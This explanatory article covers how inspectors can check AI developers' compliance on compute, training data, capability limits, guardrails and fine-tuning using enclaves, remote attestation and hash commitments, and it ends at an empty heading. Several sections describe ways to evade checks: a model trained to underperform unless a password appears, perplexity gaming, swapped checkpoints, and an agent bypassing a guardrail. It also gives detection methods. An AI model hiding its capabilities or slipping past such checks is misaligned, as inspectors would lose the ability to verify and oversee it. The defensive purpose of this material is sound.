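# Proving compliance to an inspector while keeping model weights and training data secret

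## Two parties that distrust each other, and what each keeps secret

Verification in AI governance means giving an inspector, such as a hired auditor, a regulator or a foreign government, good reason to believe that an AI developer is following a rule. This is hard because the evidence lies in things the developer will not show: the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model), the training data, and the code and methods behind the model. The inspector has no reason to trust results from a computer the developer owns, and it may have to keep some tests secret because they lose their value once the developer has read them. In one proposed solution, which comes from cloud computing, both sides agree on a program, run it on the secret material inside a sealed part of a processor, and release only the program's answer.

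The question became pressing in the second half of 2026, when people inside the leading companies began to ask for limits on their own work. In July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that lab employees, including senior executives, wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and base shared safety standards on it. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on capability, with proof of safeguards before each step up. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that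 they did not say who would check that labs obey. Governments face the same problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the US-China dialogue on AI that came out of the May 2026 summit in Beijing is vulnerable to worries about access, verification and relative advantage.

Suppose a developer has a model with a trillion parameters, or weights. This size is realistic. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, gives a range from hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters for the largest models of its time. At two bytes each, the weights take up two terabytes. The developer must keep the model under a capability limit and must not have trained it on a banned dataset, such as a collection of protocols for making viruses more dangerous. The developer claims to have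 followed both rules.

The two claims require different evidence. Anyone who can run the finished model can try to measure its capability. But running it reveals little about whether a dataset was left out of training, since a model can learn virology from many permitted texts. To check the second claim, the inspector needs the training data itself or trustworthy records of it.

### The secrets on each side

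Developers keep model weights secret because anyone who copies them has the product without paying to train it. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites estimates that training a leading model already cost tens of millions of dollars. Developers also keep the architecture (the number, width and arrangement of the model's layers) and training methods secret, because a competitor who learns them can save money on computing. On one estimate in the same paper, progress in such methods has halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. Training data is expensive to assemble and may contain users' private material that data-protection law forbids the developer to pass on. The paper also mentions a less respectable motive for secrecy, which is to defend against copyright claims.

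Developers may also want to keep small facts about a model secret. OpenAI left GPT-4's architecture, including its size, out of the model's technical report. Outsiders who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers can sometimes work out how wide its internal layers are. Even a single score is sensitive. Pachocki conceded that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and published them only because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with his own company's curve and remarked that labs rarely share this kind of data. In the running example, the developer may want to hide the number that would show whether the model is under the limit, so the inspector may have to accept a yes or no answer instead.

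The inspector's first secret is its test questions. If they get into the training data, deliberately or by accident, the score no longer measures how well the model handles unfamiliar problems. Accidental leaks are common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, because a test of what a model knows about biological weapons has to contain some of that knowledge.

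The scoring code needs protection for a related reason. If a developer knows that the inspector judges a filter only by the share of harmful requests it catches, it can make the filter block nearly everything and score well with a useless product. Bucknall and colleagues compare the danger to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The cars' software detected the official test from the steering wheel position, speed, duration and air pressure, and weakened the emission controls when it detected no test. An AI developer would not need to build such a detector, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

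The inspector also keeps its suspicions secret. If it searches the training data for a particular document, the developer learns which document it is looking for, and perhaps that someone inside the company has talked. If the two parties are states, such a search could expose an intelligence source.

Bucknall and colleagues put the situation in set notation. Let P_D be the information the developer wants to keep private, and R_I the information the inspector requires for its work. There is a privacy problem when the two sets overlap:

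P_D ∩ R_I ≠ ∅

The problem is mutual when the inspector's private information also overlaps with what the developer requires:

P_I ∩ R_D ≠ ∅

The second overlap arises because the definition counts assurances as information. The developer has no obvious need to read the inspector's questions, but it wants to be sure that the inspector stays within the agreed bounds and handles what it sees with care. The simplest way to be sure is to watch the inspector at work, which reveals the questions.

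One could argue that the inspector's tests should be public so that others can judge their quality. Bucknall and colleagues answer that an accrediting body could vouch for inspectors without publishing their tests. They see an early form of this in Article 92(2) of the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission may appoint independent experts. A developer could also object that it knows its own model best. After an early audit by the group that later became METR, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues concede the point but would rather give the inspector deeper access, and they accept that the inspector will then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew. That seems the right tradeoff for a compliance check, because a developer's help is least useful when it has something to hide.

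### Soundness and secrecy

A scheme for the running example has to meet two separate requirements, soundness and secrecy. Soundness means that the developer cannot obtain a passing result, whatever it tries, if the model is over the limit or was trained on the banned dataset. Secrecy means that the inspector learns only the agreed result.

Soundness and secrecy are each easy to achieve alone, but hard to achieve together. A signed letter from the developer's chief executive reveals no secrets, but it provides no soundness. Cheating becomes much harder if the inspector has a full copy of the weights, data and training records on their own computers, but the developer then has no secrets left.

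The inspector also has to keep its tests secret from the developer. A developer that has read the questions can train a model on them, and the model may then pass without meeting the standard the test was meant to check. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, calls this teaching to the test. A leak from the inspector therefore makes the inspection unsound, though perhaps only the next one.

### Why the usual arrangements fail

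Most outside testing today goes through an API, an interface through which the inspector sends questions over the network to the developer's servers and receives the model's answers. The weights stay on those servers, which satisfies the developer, but the questions arrive there in readable form. Because of this risk, the makers of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark withheld their fully private questions from OpenAI's o3 and tested it on a "semi-private" set instead. API testing also weakens soundness. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) notes that a developer could swap the audited model for another one, and an inspector using an API has little means of noticing. The API also offers almost no evidence about the banned dataset.

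Contracts and no-logging promises are meant to keep the inspector's test questions confidential. Isaac, Messing and Lum of Google write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that such safeguards have long done so for outside test questions. They may well be right about most cases, but the inspector cannot tell. A contract punishes only a breach that somebody discovers, and a copied question leaves no trace on the inspector's side. Even when a developer makes the promise in good faith, an engineer may forget to exclude a log file from the next training run.

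If the developer instead hands its weights to the inspector, the inspector's questions stay secret, but the developer loses control of its most valuable file. Trask and colleagues report that some evaluators do receive weights for high-stakes work, mostly those with deep ties to the developer. They know of no case in which an outside evaluator received a frontier model's weights in readable form just to protect the integrity of a benchmark. The weights alone would not settle the claim about the dataset, and the inspector would still have to check whether the file it received is the model that customers use.

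One possible compromise is a supervised reading room, where the inspector's staff examine what they need at a secure site and leave without copies. Beers and Toner describe the practical burdens of existing access: long legal negotiations, a secure physical facility, and limits on the questions that researchers may ask. Harack adds a deeper objection, that people remember what they have seen. Both sides can read a program line by line to confirm that it keeps only the result, but no one can confirm the same of an inspector. The developer also sees which materials the inspector's staff examine.

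METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what supervised access can and cannot achieve. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually deep access to the company, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that redactions took place, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers who have not seen the redacted evidence still have to take METR's word, which a foreign government is unlikely to do.

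Bucknall and colleagues consider a neutral go-between who sees both sides' secrets and passes on only the verdict. They doubt that developers would readily give up that much control, and somebody would have to make sure the go-between is honest and unbiased. An enclave is meant to let a machine fill this role. Trask and colleagues illustrate the idea with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without telling each other their balances. The millionaires agree on a short program, load it into a sealed computer, each enter a number, and receive one answer before the computer erases everything. In an AI inspection, the weights and the secret questions would take the place of the two balances.

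### How an enclave convinces someone far away

The method relies on two standard cryptographic tools. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The hash of the two terabytes of weights in the running example is a line of text that can serve as their fingerprint. With a public-key signature, the owner of a key pair signs messages with the private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can confirm that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message since.

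An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and shuts out everything else on the machine, including the operating system and the administrator. Large models run mostly on separate accelerator chips such as GPUs, so the protected zone has to extend to these as well, either through the accelerator's own encryption features or through a sealed link to the enclave on the main processor. Trask and colleagues describe how an outsider comes to trust such a thing. In outline:

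1. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. From them the chip derives a private signing key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate that vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a fresh key for encrypting its memory. It also hashes each layer of software as it loads, from the firmware up to the program that will carry out the check. The resulting hashes are the enclave's measurement.
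3. The inspector sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the nonce and a public key that the enclave has just generated for itself. This is remote attestation.
5. The inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. It looks for its own nonce, which rules out a recording of some earlier, honest report. It then compares the measurement with the value it expects for the software both sides approved.
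6. Only if everything matches does the inspector release the key that decrypts its test questions, over a channel locked to the enclave's new public key. The developer goes through the same steps before it releases the key to the weights.
7. The enclave decrypts both, runs the check, sends out the result and shuts down. Its memory key disappears with it.

The comparison in the fifth step is meaningful only if the inspector knows which software produces which hash. This requires the software to be reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same program down to the last bit. Otherwise the measurement shows that some fixed program is running, but not which one. Attestation also doesn't show whether the approved program is any good or whether the file it received is the real model, so an enclave can return a correctly signed result about the wrong weights.

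Everything above depends on the chip maker. The secrets in the chip must never leak, and the manufacturer must guard the keys it uses to certify its chips and must not help the machine's owner cheat. It also writes the lowest layers of software, which are closed, so the inspector cannot rebuild them from source. Trask and colleagues find this tolerable, partly because those layers are the same for every customer and give the operator no way to single out one victim. The signed report also shows which security version of that software the chip is running, and the inspector can refuse any version below a minimum it chooses. Trask and colleagues claim that the machine's owner and the manufacturer would have to collude to break the guarantees, not that the system removes the need for trust.

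### When the machine belongs to the party under inspection

That claim fits the situation engineers built enclaves for. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three roles in ordinary use: a model owner, a user with private data, and a service provider that rents out the computers. The owner and the user want protection from the provider. The provider has little to gain from any particular answer, and it has thousands of other customers who would leave if they caught it spying.

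In an inspection, the developer may own the machine or belong to the company that does. When Google DeepMind let outsiders test a model in an enclave in 2026, for example, the enclave ran in Google's own cloud. The party with physical access to the hardware then also has a reason to falsify the result. A single result matters a great deal to that party, and it can spend months alone with the chips.

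Running the enclave on the developer's own machine also changes what it protects. Memory encryption now hides the inspector's questions from the developer, who already has the weights. Attestation also mainly serves the inspector, who needs to know that the approved check really ran. The developer's secrets are safe because the inspector cannot log in and the program outputs only the agreed result. If the developer breaks the enclave, the inspector's questions are exposed and the inspector can no longer trust the answers. Even if the encryption holds, the developer can still switch the machine off. A developer that expects to fail can therefore prevent any result from appearing, so the parties need to agree beforehand how to treat a missing answer.

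### An auditor, a regulator, a rival state

How much this matters depends on what else holds the parties to their word. An auditor whom the developer has hired or invited can take much on trust, because both are subject to the same courts, both have reputations to protect, and a contract covers most of what could go wrong. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company plans to bring in outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. In such a setting, an enclave mainly guards against accidents and keeps the auditor's questions secret. But the auditor depends on the developer's goodwill. Bucknall and colleagues note that outside evaluations rest on voluntary agreements, so a developer that dislikes the terms can walk away.

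A domestic regulator can have the legal power to demand records, punish false statements and insist on using a machine that it bought itself. American practice has not yet gone that far. Under a federal framework that Fortune (2026) described in August, developers may voluntarily give the government certain closed models for up to 30 days before release. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill from July, provides for independent verification organisations and defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. With a domestic regulator, the developer has more to fear than the inspector does. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly drafted duty to submit to evaluation could compromise the models' security, and a government office that stored several companies' weights would attract thieves. An enclave would let the regulator run its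 tests without holding the weights.

Harack thinks existing enclaves are probably good enough for both settings, at least for commercial models and other material of low to medium sensitivity. He does not extend this to state secrets. Nobody designed the technology to withstand the United States or China, and he would not rely on it if either tried hard to break it. The research organisation RAND has defined five security levels for model weights. The top two, meant to protect against attackers of roughly this class, call for enclaves with added protection against physical attack.

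Rival states can assume almost nothing about each other. No court has authority over them, each has a motive to steal the other's model, and each has laboratories that can take a chip apart. The chip maker is no longer neutral either, because Intel, AMD and Nvidia, whose enclaves most of these designs use, are American companies. If the developer in the running example is American, a Chinese inspector would have to believe that the US government has never pressed any of them for a signing key. If the developer is Chinese and uses the same chips, it may suspect a back door, while the American inspector worries about what Chinese engineers have done to the hardware since buying it. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, therefore treat methods based on oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary, and caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity.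 Harack's proposal for this setting moves the check to a secure data centre that both states oversee.

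## Turning a rule into a check that a program can run

An enclave can prove that one particular program ran on one particular input. The developer and the inspector therefore have to write the rule down as a program before the hardware is of any use. "Do not build dangerous models" gives a programmer nothing to write. "The model answers fewer than 60% of these 500 questions correctly" does, once both sides have agreed how to put the questions and mark the answers. In general, a check is a function

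r = f(x, s)

where s stands for the private assets, x for whatever the inspector supplies, such as test questions or a limit, and r for the result.

Turning a rule into a program loses some of the rule's meaning. A developer can then break the rule without attacking the enclave by finding conduct that the rule forbids but the program passes. How easy this is depends on the claim being checked.

| Claim | Private inputs | What the program does | Result |
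|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute stayed under a cap | Logs of all jobs on the developer's chips; code and data of a few sampled jobs | Adds up the operations in the logs and reruns the sampled jobs to test them | Under or over the cap |
| Training left out a kind of data, or kept it to a certain share | Training data | Counts the matching records and divides by the total | A count, a share, or yes/no |
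| A capability or perplexity score respects a limit | Weights | Runs the model on the inspector's test and scores it | The score, or yes/no |
| A safeguard ran on each request | The developer's model or agent, with its instructions | Passes requests and answers through the safeguard | The answer, with a signed statement |
| Fine-tuning followed the agreed procedure | Weights, training data, saved intermediate states | Repeats randomly chosen pieces of the training and compares | Match or mismatch |

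### Training compute under a cap

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For language models, a common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that make up the training text. If the trillion-parameter model in the running example was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and every parameter was used to process every token, the total is 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the Frontier Act's 10^26 threshold for a frontier model.

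The calculation is simple, but the developer supplies the token count. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to test that count, called compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the inspector checks the register by rerunning some of the declared jobs. The developer then has to show that the unexplained chip time is too short for a violation. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. A company with 100,000 such chips has 876 million chip-hours a year, so it would have to account for about 92% of them. Scher and Thiergart expect the reruns to need a data centre that both sides trust, which they say would be difficult to achieve. They also doubt that an inspector could reliably tell training from other work by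 outward signs such as power consumption if a state were trying to disguise it.

A developer can cheat by training on chips that never appear in the register, which the next section covers. It can also report every operation honestly and still defeat the cap's purpose. Epoch AI's *three issues undermining compute based ai policies* points out that training techniques differ in how much capability they yield per unit of compute. Its main example is reasoning training, a late stage that teaches a model to work through problems at length. A developer at the cap can move operations from ordinary training into this stage and get a stronger model for the same total. The cap also weakens over time. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, the rate Bucknall and colleagues cite, then after two years an unchanged cap will admit models that would have needed eight times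 as much compute at the start.

The two sides also have to decide which operations count. If the cap covers only the final run, the developer can have an older model write and filter training text for months beforehand, and none of that work will show up in the total.

### Data left out, or kept to a share

For the banned collection of virus protocols, the simplest program hashes every training document and compares the results with the hashes of the banned ones. It misses a banned document if even one comma has been changed. A program that searches for long shared passages would still catch that document, but it would miss a paraphrase or a translation. Catching those requires a classifier, perhaps a language model, that identifies what a document is about, and classifiers make mistakes. If the training set has ten billion documents and the classifier wrongly flags one harmless document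 in 10,000, an honest developer will get about a million flags. The rule therefore has to allow some flags, and a dishonest developer can hide real protocols among them.

Researchers study claims about shares under the name property attestation. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a technical mechanism by which a developer proves to a customer or regulator that a model has a certain property. The paper's standard case is the proportion of training records with a given attribute, such as the share that describe women, compared with a required value that both sides know. In this paper, the inspector builds the attestation mechanism using its own data from the same distribution. The group's next paper, *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), describes inferring a dataset's makeup from the finished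 model as unreliable, and instead has an enclave read the data directly.

Laminator uses four enclaves, each running a short measuring script:

1. The dataset enclave reads the training data, computes the share, and signs it together with the data's hash.
2. The training enclave trains the model and signs the hashes of the data, the architecture and the finished weights.
3. The metric enclave runs the model on test data and signs its accuracy, fairness or robustness together with the model's hash.
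4. The inference enclave ties each answer the model later gives to the hash of the model and of the input.

The hashes link the statements. If the dataset enclave and the training enclave both signed the same data hash, the inspector can conclude that this model was trained on data with that share, without seeing the model or the data. Measuring and signing took between 0.36% and 2.05% of running time for the share of a sensitive attribute, and at most 0.32% for training. Those percentages leave out the overhead of moving the work into an enclave, because the baseline was already running in one. The models were also tiny by current standards. The largest had under 15 million parameters, and a text model with two million took about 59 hours to train on an ordinary processor. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping group, extended the approach to large language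 models by joining an Intel enclave to an Nvidia H100 GPU, and reports less than 11% overhead for common operations.

Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that these signatures, like any attestation, do not show that the program itself is correct. If a developer proves that it trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits how much a model retains about any single record, the proof confirms that the routine ran but not that it was free of bugs. A program also cannot tell from a file where its contents came from, so Laminator relies on provenance certificates from outside bodies that the inspector already trusts.

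A developer can also use a cruder trick to meet a limit on shares, which is to change what counts as a record. Suppose a rule limits biology protocols to 1% of records, and a developer has 20,000 protocols among a million documents, or 2%. If the developer splits each of the other 980,000 documents into three records, the protocols fall to 0.68% of the records, but the model reads exactly the same text. Counting tokens instead of records prevents this, but the developer can still pad the dataset with text that the model hardly learns from.

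### A score under a limit

The usual capability score is the fraction of test questions that a model M answers correctly. For N questions x_i with right answers y_i, it is

A = (1/N) · Σ 1[M(x_i) = y_i]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Benchmarks of this kind wear out as models improve, which is part of the attraction of perplexity. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity summarises the probabilities p that it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

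PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)) )

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the average negative logarithm is 1.386. The perplexity is exp(1.386), or 4, the same as for a blind guess among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 would have a perplexity of 2.83. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on perplexity is a value that models may not go below. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

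Pachocki argued that training a language model is training a compressor of text, and that progress in compression underlies the other advances. He proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Altman and Brockman's call for agreed limits, reported by Constantin, made the idea central to OpenAI's policy. Pachocki put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said it has since dropped below 0.8. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to OpenAI's 13 published models and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that.

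Kaplan accepted that loss is an excellent research tool but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. A developer can shift the number by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. And a limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. His examples are convincing. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes that gain largely to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.902, but scored only 137. A minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would therefore have banned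 GPT-4.5 and permitted the more capable o3.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that reasoning models with downloadable weights improve at a fixed perplexity about half as fast as the best such models improve overall, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading companies, which he calls far from given, a perplexity cap could at most halve the pace of improvement, which would still be a large slowdown. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think the cap would be good, though worse than other ways of pacing development.

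Gaming is a more serious problem for an inspector. Larsen and colleagues point out that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give almost no probability to words like "zero", so its perplexity on ordinary text would be very high, and its owner could pass the check with a model far beyond the limit. Even honest developers may get figures that can't be compared, because perplexity depends on how a model cuts text into tokens (O’Shei, 2026, *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*). If two models give the same text the same overall probability, with a negative logarithm of 1,000, but one cuts it into 400 tokens and the other into 500, the averages per token are 2.5 and 2.0, and the perplexities are 12.2 and 7.4. Dividing by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens removes this difference.

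An inspector could not simply adopt OpenAI's published measurements, because OpenAI took them on a private sample of its own code. For secret weights, the check would have to work roughly as follows. The enclave loads the base model, meaning the weights as they stood before reinforcement learning, since later training changes the probabilities. It runs the model over a text that both sides have accepted, adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities the model gives to the tokens, divides by the number of bytes, and reports whether the result is above the floor. This takes little compute. At about two operations per parameter per token, running the trillion-parameter model over ten million tokens would take about 14 chip-hours on the chip assumed earlier. It is harder to make sure that the developer has handed over the real base model and has not spoiled it first, for instance by training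 it slightly further so that it does badly on the test's format.

### What access to the weights adds

The same worry applies to every claim that a model is weak. A test records what the model did under the conditions of the test. If a model scores 45% on bare questions but could have reached 80% with worked examples, tools and time to reason, the test has shown only that its ability is at least 45%. A score is a lower bound:

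measured score ≤ best score the model could reach

A test can understate a model's ability. This does no harm when the rule sets a minimum, such as a required level of accuracy. When the rule sets a maximum, a score above the limit proves a breach, but a score below it proves little unless the inspector worked to draw out the model's best performance. The developer has an incentive not to help with this, and can train the model to fail on questions of a certain type unless the prompt contains a password.

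An inspector who can only ask the model questions can rephrase them, add examples, allow longer reasoning, and keep the best of many attempts, but will find the password only by luck. A very low score can sometimes reveal concealment. A model with no knowledge of a subject should get about a quarter of four-option questions right, so a score of 5% on 500 questions means that the model is using information about the right answers to avoid them.

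With access to the weights, the program can fine-tune the model, or train it a little further, on a few hundred solved problems of the same kind and then test it again. If the score jumps from 45% to 80%, the model probably had the ability all along, because so few examples are unlikely to have taught it. Fine-tuning would also undo much of the effect of deliberately worsening the model's perplexity. The program can also train a small classifier to predict the right answer from the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes a question, and see whether the classifier succeeds where the model's own answers are wrong. In both cases the inspector needs a control, such as a genuinely weak model that gets identical treatment, in case the extra training taught the skill instead of uncovering it.

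An enclave makes this kind of access easier to grant, but the result is still a lower bound, and the two sides have to agree in advance how much effort is enough. They also have to pay for that effort, and fine-tuning a model of this size takes several times as much memory as running it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart wrote that the science of evaluation was still young, and warned that many important properties might remain impossible to verify even if all security and authenticity problems were solved.

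### A safeguard on every request

A guardrail is a program that screens an AI system's inputs and outputs and blocks any it classifies as unsafe. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a developer prove to a user that a particular guardrail handled a particular answer. The guardrail is open source and sits inside a wrapper program whose measurement anyone can compute. The enclave loads and measures the wrapper, then takes in the developer's private agent (an AI system that can use tools) as a secret input. All messages and tool calls pass through the wrapper. For each answer, the enclave signs a statement containing the measurement and a hash of the request and answer, so that nobody can attach the statement to a different answer.

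The team tested it with agents running on Amazon's enclaves. They altered the guardrail's code 10 times, the signed statement 100 times and the answer 100 times, and verification detected every change. Running the guardrail and producing the answer took 25% to 38% longer than without an enclave, and the signature added about a tenth of a second. The rented machine cost roughly 18 times as much per hour as the cheapest ordinary machine that was adequate. The language model ran outside the enclave, behind an API that the user had to trust. A developer that wanted to cover its own weights would have to put them in the enclave too.

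Jin and colleagues insist that nobody should advertise this as proof of safety, because a signature can be valid even when the guardrail misjudges a request. In their measurements, one guardrail, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe content in a standard test set, and 41% of what it flagged was harmless. Because the guardrail is public, a malicious developer can also practise against a copy until they find wording that gets through. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail, so the paper suggests admitting only text instructions, with no executable code. More broadly, it recommends demanding guardrails that the research community has tested and recognises as good practice.

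A signed statement covers only one answer, which is as much of a problem for a regulator as the guardrail's errors. A developer could run the guardrail for users who ask for proof and serve everyone else from a second set of machines without it. To rule this out, the inspector would need to know about every copy of the model in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a data centre with strong security and monitoring it closely, which is much more work than checking signatures.

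### The agreed fine-tuning procedure

A rule may also require a developer to train in a certain way, for example by fine-tuning a model on an agreed safety dataset for an agreed number of steps. Running the whole job in an enclave would prove that the developer complied, but large models don't fit into most enclaves' memory, and training can be far slower. *Trusting What You Cannot See*, by Jin, Zhang and colleagues at Virginia Tech and Washington University (2026), reports that a small image model took about 31 times as long to train in an enclave. The paper's system, AFTUNE, lets training run on ordinary chips and checks samples of it afterwards.

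AFTUNE divides a training run into a grid of layers by training steps. Each block of the grid covers a few layers over a few steps. A block's inputs determine everything that happens inside it, so the developer saves only the states at its edges. These are the activations and gradients (which determine how each layer changes) that pass between groups of layers, and the weights at the start and end of each group of steps. The developer sends the customer hashes of these states as commitments, so it can't alter the record later. After training, the customer picks blocks at random. An enclave on an ordinary processor recomputes them and compares the results with the record, allowing for small rounding differences between machines.

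If a cheating developer has tampered with k blocks and the customer checks a fraction π of them all, the chance of detection is about

P ≈ 1 − (1 − π)^k

If 100 of 1,000 blocks are false, checking ten at random gives a 65% chance of finding at least one false block. The chance of detection depends on how many blocks the cheating affects. In calculations for the model Llama-3.1-8B, skipping half the training steps affects so many blocks that a 5% sample catches it 99.3% of the time. Poisoning a tenth of the training data affects fewer blocks, so a random 20% sample finds it only 36% of the time, while a 10% sample of the blocks where data enters the model finds it 98% of the time. If the developer alters a tenth of the parameters at a single step, checking half of all blocks gives at most a 50% chance of detecting it. The customer must also keep its choice of blocks secret until all the hashes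 have been submitted, or the developer can cheat in blocks that won't be checked.

The rounding allowance can also hide fraud. Jin, Zhang and colleagues showed that when a model answers requests in bfloat16, a compact number format common in AI, the normal differences between machines are as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter an answer. They recommend a more precise format for checking answers. Planting a harmful behaviour during training required far larger changes to the weights, which the check could distinguish from rounding differences. For a model with 14 billion parameters, AFTUNE lengthened training by 11% to 28% and needed at least 179 gigabytes of storage for 2,048 training examples. If storage grows in proportion, a million examples would need about 87 terabytes, and a trillion-parameter model would need far more.

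AFTUNE is designed for a cloud customer who supplies the training data and already knows its hash. In an inspection, the developer supplies the data and keeps it secret, so a perfect match proves that training followed the procedure on some fixed file. That file may still contain the banned protocols, so the inspector also needs a check of the data. The developer could also follow the procedure, fine-tune the result a second time, and deploy that version. AFTUNE can expose this by checking the model's answers against the weights from the verified run, but only if the inspector can sample the answers that real customers receive.

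## Showing that the check ran on the real model and the real data

None of these checks can show that the developer loaded the real files, because the enclave's measurement covers only the software. The developer could therefore pass them with substitute files, without attacking the hardware. In the running example, it could load a weaker model with the same architecture, such as one of the early checkpoints it already has in storage (copies of the weights saved partway through training). The enclave could then correctly sign a statement that a trillion-parameter model scored 45% on the inspector's test. To pass the data check, the developer could delete the virus protocols from a copy of the training set and submit that copy.

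The enclave can at least hash every file it reads and include the hashes in the signed result. The inspector then knows that the file with a given hash scored 45%, but still needs evidence connecting that hash to the model customers use and to the training run that produced it.

### Fixing a file in advance

The developer can start by publishing each file's hash as a commitment before it learns what the inspector will ask for. A hash published on the day of the inspection proves only that nobody has swapped the file since then. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website, follows the same principle by separating the capture and commitment of evidence from its evaluation, which takes place on machines cut off from outside networks.

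A plain hash hides a file only if nobody can guess the content. Two terabytes of weights are safe, but a short configuration file can be guessed. If the number of layers is the only unknown in it, an outsider can hash a version for every number from 1 to 500 and see which one matches. Training documents are often guessable too, since many are public web pages. If the developer published a plain hash of each document, a newspaper could hash its own articles and find out which ones the developer had used.

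The usual remedy is a salt, a long random string that the developer joins to the file before hashing:

c = H(salt ‖ file)

With a 256-bit salt, an outsider who guesses the file correctly still has to find the right salt among 2^256 possibilities. To open the commitment, the developer reveals the file and the salt, and the inspector recomputes c. The developer can't use the salt to pass off a different file, because that would require finding two inputs with the same hash, which is impractical. Each document needs its own salt, or opening one document would expose all the others to guessing. Salting also prevents the inspector from searching the published hashes for banned documents, so that search has to run inside the enclave, where the program can read the documents themselves.

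A single hash of the whole training set would force the developer to open everything or nothing. A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left, avoids this. For a dataset in four pieces, or shards, with salted hashes h1 to h4, the tree is

h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)

h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)

root = H(h12 ‖ h34)

The developer publishes only the root. To open the third shard, it hands over that shard, its salt, h4 and h12. The inspector computes h3 from the shard and the salt, then h34, then the root, and checks that the result matches the published root. Doubling the number of shards adds one hash to the proof, so opening one document out of ten billion takes 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte. The developer can commit to a series of checkpoints in the same way and open one of them. It should also commit to the number of records, so that the inspector can sample from all of them.

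None of this makes the content true. If the developer removed the protocols before it published the root, the root fixes the cleaned dataset.

### The model in training, under test and in service

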